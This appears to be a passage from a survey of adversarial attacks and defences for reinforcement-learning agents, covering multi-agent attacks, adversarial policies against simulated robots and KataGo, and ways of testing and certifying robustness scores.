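IBAL has the highest natural win rate for all three types of army, so here adversarial training appears to improve ordinary performance. The gain is clearest for Terran, but training with random actions gave about two thirds of it, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from practising with unreliable teammates of any kind. For Zerg, the difference between IBAL and plain QMIX is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison did not include WALL or ROMANCE.

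The same pattern appeared in a foraging game where agents must work together to collect heavy items. With ten agents, the interaction-breaking attack cut plain QMIX's success rate from 97 to 56 per cent and ATLA's from 94 to 50, while IBAL's fell only from 96 to 95.

IBAL also trains faster than WALL, ROMANCE and ATLA, because it needs neither a Transformer nor an adversary that learns by reinforcement. Averaged over four StarCraft maps, 10 million steps took 56 hours with IBAL, compared with 47 for plain QMIX, about 100 for WALL and ROMANCE, and 106 for ATLA.

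### Small attacks on observations and actions together

The interaction-breaking attack erases readings completely. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, asked what happens when an attacker makes only small changes to both observations and actions. They worked with teams of three or six predators that chase prey on a plane, with continuous movements. At each step, their attack picks some of the agents at random and proceeds in two stages. It first searches for a harmful false reading, then waits for the agent's response and searches for a harmful change to that action. Both searches climb the gradient of

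$$L = -\alpha\, Q(\hat{s}, a') + \beta\,\|a' - a\|_2$$

where a is the action the agents would have taken without attack and a′ is the altered one. The first term rewards a low estimated value, and the second rewards any large change in behaviour, which helps when the critic's estimates are poor. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.99, with budgets of 0.02 for each reading and 0.05 for each part of the action.

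They tested three defences: training against PA-AD, training against ATLA's learned adversary, and M3DDPG, which assumes that teammates act harmfully. The table gives the average reward over 2,500 episodes with three agents under attack.

| Team | Defence | No attack | Observations only | Actions only | Both | Loss under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | None | 134.6 | 131.8 | 129.7 | 127.3 | 5.4% |
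| Three agents | PA-AD | 140.4 | 135.7 | 133.1 | 130.7 | 6.9% |
| Three agents | ATLA | 122.3 | 119.8 | 115.0 | 113.8 | 7.0% |
| Three agents | M3DDPG | 136.3 | 136.5 | 129.5 | 127.4 | 6.6% |
| Six agents | None | 311.6 | 307.0 | 301.2 | 296.6 | 4.8% |
| Six agents | PA-AD | 314.4 | 306.9 | 307.9 | 299.3 | 4.8% |
| Six agents | ATLA | 316.3 | 313.4 | 311.6 | 306.2 | 3.2% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that existing defences cannot stop the joint attack, and that a well-defended team may even be more vulnerable because its networks give the attacker more accurate gradients. Their results support neither conclusion well. The attack lowers reward by 3 to 7 per cent, which is more than chance would produce over so many episodes but small compared with the spread of 70 to 100 points between episodes. The defended three-agent teams lost 1 to 2 points more than the undefended team, a difference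 that chance could easily explain. The six-agent team trained with ATLA lost less than the undefended six-agent team.

The combined attack did the most damage in every row, but it also had the largest total budget, since it used both budgets at once. When Guo and colleagues attacked another undefended team with a fixed total budget, splitting it between observations and actions worked no better than using all of it on observations. An observation budget of 0.04 alone did about as much damage as budgets of 0.03 each for observations and actions.

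The small losses don't prove that the teams are robust either. SAJA computes its attack one step at a time and doesn't train an adversary. It also evaluates actions in the false state rather than the true one, an error in early critic attacks that Zhang and colleagues corrected in 2020. Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the search simple to isolate the effect of combining the two attacks. An attacker that plans ahead might do far more harm with the same budgets.

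### Opponents that win without playing well

All these attackers can interfere with an agent's sensors or motors. An ordinary opponent can only act in the world it shares with the agent. For example, a pedestrian can step into a car's view but cannot alter single pixels in its camera. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that acting in the shared world can be enough for a successful attack.

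The victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments were simulated robots that had learned two-player games by *self-play*, in which an agent trains against earlier versions of its opponent. Self-play is a kind of adversarial training, so these robots should have been hard to exploit. The researchers froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it with PPO. Because the victim was frozen, the new opponent faced an ordinary MDP, as ATLA's adversary does. The opponent trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's 680 million or more, and needed no access to the victim's network.

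In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over too, although the blocker never touched it.

Unfamiliarity alone did not explain this, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This blind runner beat the adversarial blocker 99 per cent of the time, but the normal blocker now won 78 per cent of games against it. The adversary therefore exploits the same readings that help the runner in a normal game, and removing them improves robustness but lowers natural performance.

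The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling a player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary beat two others less often than normal opponents did. The attack also did worse when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. The victims then saw only 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints instead of 24, which left the adversary less to manipulate.

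### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to keep training the victim against the opponent that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with two versions of the runner. One trained only against the adversarial blocker, and the other trained against either that blocker or a normal one, chosen at random for each game.

The runner trained only against the adversary and the runner with mixed training both cut the adversarial blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. But the first lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The second kept more of that ability, though its natural performance still fell, with the normal blocker winning 57 per cent of games against it, about nine points more than before.

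Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack by training a new blocker against each retrained runner. The new blockers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. Testing the retrained runners only against the old opponent would have suggested that the problem was solved.

The defence did, however, force the new blockers to obstruct the runner physically, by lying across its path and tripping it, instead of merely confusing it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that more rounds of retraining might eventually protect against a range of opponents. They proposed continually adding new opponents to a population and training against each one for a long period, so that the victim does not just adapt to the latest. RAP uses several adversaries at once for a similar reason, but keeps their number fixed.

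### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots in these games were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and two passes in a row end the game.

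KataGo learned by self-play. Its network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines how the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top professional or a leading European player, depending on the estimate. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human.

Wang and colleagues' adversary could make only legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. It used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas ordinary Go programs search as if the opponent would play the way they do. The adversary began with random weights and trained against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo before it played the strongest.

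An adversary wins far more often when it predicts its victim's moves accurately. Against KataGo with just 8 visits, one adversary won 15 per cent of games when it predicted replies from the victim's network alone, and 88 per cent when it also simulated the victim's search.

This first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, though human amateurs could beat the adversary. It claimed a small corner of the board and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed as if the game were won, and the adversary passed too. Under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, territory that still contains enemy stones does not count, so the adversary won on points.

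Wang and colleagues closed this loophole with a fixed rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The rule weakened normal play only slightly. Without search, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one, and it won 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

Running the attack again on the defended program exposed a different weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. This *cyclic* attack won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo without search and 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 96 per cent, when KataGo used 4,096 visits. More search helped, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of games against the undefended version with 10 million visits per move.

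The adversary played poorly enough that most amateurs could beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Ability in Go therefore does not form a simple ranking. Self-play can miss such a weakness because the program only plays opponents much like itself, and none of KataGo's had learned to aim for the ring.

One measure of a defence is how much more computation the next successful attack needs. The first adversary trained for 20 days on a single graphics processor, using 0.13 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo. The attacks as a whole used less than 14 per cent of KataGo's computation, so the cyclic attack may have needed up to a hundred times as much as the first. Part of that increase came from training the cyclic attack to beat a program that searches, rather than from the rule about passing.

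Once someone has found the attack, using it takes very little effort. The cyclic adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against, and human experts learned to win with the same strategy without a computer's help. A simple rule can remove the passing loophole, but not this weakness. Wang and colleagues report that versions of KataGo later trained specifically against the cyclic attack still had the underlying vulnerability.

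## How can a robustness score be checked?

KataGo's rule against careless passing seemed to work until Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against it. Any attacked return carries the same risk. If testers try attacks ν₁ to ν_n on a policy π, the lowest return they find is never below the true worst case:

$$\min_{i=1,\ldots,n} V^{\pi,\nu_i} \ \ge\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{B}} V^{\pi,\nu}$$

Better attacks bring the measured return down towards the true worst-case value. Some calculations instead prove a lower bound on the return under any attack within the budget.

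### Signs of a weak attack

A perfect adversary never raises a policy's return, because it can always show the policy the true readings. A larger budget also never makes it less harmful. An attack that breaks either rule is probably far from the worst case.

In the tests that Oikarinen and colleagues ran for RADIAL-RL, their defended agent for Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, scored slightly higher under attack (33.4) than without it (33.2). An SA-PPO agent for Walker2d also scored higher when the attack budget doubled, earning 3,264 at 0.075 and 3,652 at 0.15. Chance could explain differences this small, but Oikarinen and colleagues also attribute them to the attack, which only tries to change the agent's action and sometimes changes it to a better one.

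### What a sound test needs

Checking a robustness score requires an adaptive attack, with the attacker tuned for each agent. Andam and colleagues found that attack settings that work on one defence often fail on another, so reusing one well-tuned attacker overstates the robustness of every agent except the one it was tuned on. A sound test also needs several families of attack, since even the well-tuned attackers in ATLA's tests did far less damage than PA-AD. The attacker also needs enough training. If the agent's return is still falling when that training ends, the reported score is too high.

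*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that trains three families of attack (robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD) separately against each agent, runs each attack for 1,000 episodes and reports the lowest return. Testing eight methods in one environment took about 11,056 processor-hours, or nine days on 50 processor cores. By comparison, training a RADIAL agent for a walking robot took about an hour and a half on a desktop processor.

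The robustness score also depends on which agent is reported. That paper first narrows the candidates by natural return, then reports the one that does best under attack. Suppose five agents trained with the same method have lowest returns under attack of 500, 900, 1,200, 1,900 and 2,800. The best agent scores 2,800, but someone who trains a single agent should expect a result closer to the median, 1,200. Either figure should appear with the same agent's natural return, because otherwise a robot that can barely walk may seem robust.

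The minimum return over all attacks depends on a single attack. Andam and colleagues therefore also use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the most harmful share of attacks. With 432 attacks and a share of 5 per cent, CVaR averages roughly the 22 lowest returns. They recommend a small share where rare failures are unacceptable.

Adding weak attacks to a test can raise an agent's CVaR but not its minimum return. Suppose the two lowest returns under ten attacks are 500 and 1,500. The worst 10 per cent is one attack, so CVaR is 500. Adding ten weak attacks that each leave the agent with a return of 3,000 means the worst 10 per cent covers two attacks, and CVaR rises to 1,000 although the agent is no safer.

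### RoAd-RL: the same test for everyone

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) offers a software library that gives policies, attacks, defences and measures a common interface, with fixed random seeds and budgets. Its defences filter the observations of an agent that has already been trained, whereas RobustRLlib mostly compares ways of training. RoAd-RL's main score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the undefended agent's result without attack, so a score of 1 means no loss.

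Mohan and colleagues ran 600 episodes for each of 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. The agents land a spacecraft or drive on a motorway. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging the last three observations | Rounding the readings | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, deep Q-learning, fast gradient sign | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
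| Lander, SAC, ten-step gradient attack | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Motorway, SAC, ten-step gradient attack | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.170 |
| Motorway, PPO, any attack | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted. On the lander task, this did much more harm than the attacks did. On the motorway task, averaging nearly halved the score of a SAC agent that the attacks had not hurt at all, although Mohan and colleagues call averaging consistently strong.

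The PPO driver probably does the same thing whatever it observes, which would explain its perfect scores. On the lander, PPO without any defence scored as high as 1.47 under attack. Mohan and colleagues warn against calling this robustness, because the agent had learned the task badly and the disturbances happened to help.

RoAd-RL makes tests repeatable, but this first benchmark is not yet a sound test. All three attacks follow the policy's gradient one step at a time, and none accounts for the filter. An attacker that pushed the readings in the same direction for several steps might get past the filter's averaging. The benchmark also includes only one trained agent for each algorithm and task. Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training to a later version.

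### Choosing a checkpoint by its attacked score

Attacked scores can also decide which version of an agent to keep. The choice matters because robustness can fall late in training, as it did for ATLA's Hopper. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without blocking each other. Each robot sees a 5-by-5 window, and all four use the same network. Every fourth iteration, the program computes

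$$\text{Score}(\pi)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{a}\ \sum_{\epsilon\in\{0.10,\,0.20\}}\text{Success}(\pi;a,\epsilon)$$

where a is either the fast gradient sign attack or a ten-step gradient attack. It keeps the version, or *checkpoint*, with the highest score.

According to Ahmed, choosing by natural success usually kept an early, rather fragile version, while choosing by attacked score kept a later one with slightly less natural reward and much better worst-case results. Ahmed gives no figures for this comparison, so the selection rule's share of the gains below is unknown. The first defence, Adv-PPO, also trains on attacks computed from a frozen ordinary policy and includes SA-PPO's penalty. The second adds MACER, a term that rewards actions for staying the same under random noise. The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

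| Training | No attack | Average of 21 attack settings | Lowest of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

Each checkpoint's score comes from eight episodes per setting, or 128 attempts by a robot to reach its goal. Near 90 per cent success, the standard error is at least 2.7 points, so the highest score is partly due to luck. Ahmed keeps this luck out of the final results by testing on new maps. But the final test includes the same two gradient attacks used to select the checkpoint, along with random sensor errors, and doesn't include a learned adversary.

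One result suggests that the gradient search is weak. Ahmed attributes plain PPO's score of 2.5 per cent to a single gradient step at a budget of 0.20. A ten-step search at the same budget, restarted from five random points, left plain PPO at 72.5 per cent. A good search should do at least as much damage as one step, so either the ten-step search missed a far stronger attack or the 2.5 per cent came from another of the 21 settings. Ahmed does not claim to have found the true worst case.

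### The greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues' *greedy worst-case reward* (GWC) avoids searching for disturbances. It uses output bounds like those in RADIAL-RL's training, and assumes that the adversary can cause any action the bounds do not rule out. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the lowest and highest Q-value that each action could have within the budget.
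2. It finds the largest of the lowest values and keeps every action whose highest value reaches it.
3. Of these actions, it takes the one with the lowest Q-value at the true observation, and adds the reward to the total.

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 6 and 3, with ranges of 8 to 12, 4 to 9 and 1 to 5. The largest lower bound is 8. The third action's Q-value cannot reach 8, so the program takes the second action.

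An exact version, the *absolute worst-case reward*, plays out every possible sequence of actions. If the game and the agent are both deterministic, it never exceeds the true worst case, because the bounds never leave out a possible action. GWC follows only one sequence, but with two possible actions at each of 30 steps, the exact version has to follow more than a billion, so it is rarely practical.

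GWC can overestimate the worst-case reward because the action with the lowest value now does not always lead to the worst outcome later. On short stretches of Freeway, it matched the exact worst-case reward at three budgets but was too high in 3 of 40 episodes at two others. It also depends on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. For A3C, which has no Q-values, it uses the least probable action, which is not necessarily harmful.

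GWC can also be too low, because loose bounds count actions that no attack could cause. On BankHeist, an undefended A3C agent scored 1,102.5 under a ten-step gradient attack but had a GWC of 0.5. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under the attack but had a GWC of 0. Either the attack was weak or the bounds were loose, so the two figures barely narrow down each agent's true worst-case score.

A score under attack and a Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) score are much more useful when they agree. RADIAL's deep Q-learning agent scored 1,349.5 on BankHeist under attack and 1,344.5 by GWC. But RADIAL has an advantage on GWC because its training narrows the bounds that GWC uses. GWC also needs a finite list of actions, so it can't be used to test the walking robots.

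### Certificates from random noise

A *certificate* is a proven lower bound on return under any attack within a stated budget. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtain one by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to everything the agent observes. An attack then only shifts the centre of the distribution of possible observations. If σ is large compared with the shift, the old and new distributions largely overlap, so the agent's behaviour cannot change much on average.

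The difficulty is that an adversary can choose each disturbance after watching how the episode has gone so far. Kumar and colleagues extended the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, to such adaptive choices. They proved that no adversary can do more damage than in an extreme case where the whole budget goes into one reading at the first step. That case involves only two normal distributions whose centres are ε apart. If the agent's return reaches some level with probability p without attack, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

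$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a noisy agent's return is always 0, 500 or 1,000, and it earns at least 500 in 95 per cent of episodes and 1,000 in 80 per cent. Its average return is 500 × 0.95 + 500 × 0.80 = 875. With ε = σ, the two probabilities can fall no lower than about 74 and 44 per cent, so the average return is guaranteed to be at least about 589.

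Kumar and colleagues proved that no better certificate is possible without further assumptions about the task. But ε here limits the disturbance over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. The usual Hopper attack, which shifts 11 readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps, comes to about 7.9. With σ = 0.2, the formula guarantees practically nothing against it.

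The certificate also applies only to the agent with noise. When Ahmed added noise with σ = 0.10 to the path-finding policies, natural success fell to about 65 per cent, so the versions meant for use have no noise and no certificate. A certificate may also concern single actions rather than return. Ahmed computed the radius around single observations within which no disturbance changes the noisy policy's preferred action. The policy with the largest average radius had only 57.5 per cent natural success, and 0.8 per cent under its worst attack.

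### Bounds for a cautious user

Kumar and colleagues build their bound on average return from probabilities at many reward levels. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, instead optimise a bound on the average directly. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to users who dislike variation. They replace the average of the return X with

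$$U = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right], \qquad \beta<0$$

An agent that always earns 0.5 has U = 0.5. One that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability has the same average, but at β = −0.6 its U is 0.43.

Their derivation also relies on noise and a total budget for the episode, and it assumes that the adversary disturbs only the first observation. They justify this assumption by noting that an early disturbance affects everything that follows. This reason is not enough on its own, because an attack at a dangerous moment could do more harm. Kumar and colleagues' extreme case supports the assumption better when the budget is measured by the sum of squares. The program estimates the bound from sampled episodes, so the bound holds with 99 per cent confidence.

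Li, Panda and Xiang publish the bounds as curves of rescaled reward, but one of their formulas indicates how fast a guarantee weakens. If the absolute changes add up to at most ε, the total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without attack is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. The table applies this formula to their spacecraft-landing task, where σ = 0.05, and to an invented agent whose return lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.9.

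| Total budget | Largest distance | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 |

More noise would strengthen the guarantee, but it would also make the agent's readings less useful.

Training with some aversion to risk usually raised the certified bounds, especially at larger budgets. On the landing task, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A simpler task, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine that wears out, explains the pattern. Waiting too long costs more than an early repair. A cautious agent repairs sooner, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear is less likely to make it miss a necessary repair. An extremely cautious agent wastes money on repairs the machine does not need.

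### A different budget for every reading

All these tests take the error budget ε as given, and most allow the same ε for every reading. In *Beyond $L_{\infty}$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested this convention by adding a constant error to one of the Hopper's readings at a time. An ordinary PPO policy earned a return of 3,548 without errors. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle did not reduce the return (3,584), but the same error in the torso's turning speed reduced it to 415. A robot that is about to fall also tolerates less error than a stable one.

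Their method gives reading i its own budget r_i(s) in each state. It looks for the largest budgets that keep the loss of discounted return within a chosen tolerance β, which has nothing to do with the risk setting above. After several approximations, the solution is

$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

Here g_i measures how sensitive the expected return is to a small error in the reading, M_i is an upper bound on how much faster the damage grows with larger errors, and κ is a constant set by the tolerance. With κ = 2, a reading with g = 0.5 and M = 10 gets a budget of 0.15, and one with g = 1.5 and M = 25 gets 0.02.

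Chen, Liu and Katz trained four agents per method and attacked them with random noise, two gradient attacks and PA-AD. The table gives the largest loss of discounted return, first with a uniform budget and then with non-uniform budgets at a tolerance of 40. For scale, plain PPO's discounted return on HalfCheetah was 422 without an attack.

| Robot | Uniform ε | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
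| Hopper | 0.10 | 162 / 21 | 1 / 31 | 79 / 128 | 11 / 22 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 50 / 106 | 1 / 128 | 49 / 12 | 3 / 50 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 321 / 34 | 10 / 22 | 172 / 26 | 31 / 44 |

With uniform budgets, SA-PPO and WocaR-RL lose much less than PPO, and ATLA (here without memory) falls in between. The second figures do not rank the methods, because each policy gets budgets fitted to its own weaknesses, and a robust policy gets larger ones. On the Hopper, SA-PPO's budgets were larger than the other methods' for nearly every reading. SA-PPO therefore faced much larger errors than plain PPO under PA-AD at this tolerance, and its total return fell by 63 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for PPO.

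The tolerance is also approximate. The measured loss stayed within it in 77 per cent of 48 tests, but the ATLA agent on the Hopper lost more than three times the permitted amount. Stronger attacks might push the loss past the tolerance more often. Discounting also hides damage, since with γ = 0.99 a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. The SA-PPO agent on the Hopper could therefore lose most of its total return while its discounted loss stayed within the limit. Chen, Liu and Katz suggest using the average reward per step instead.
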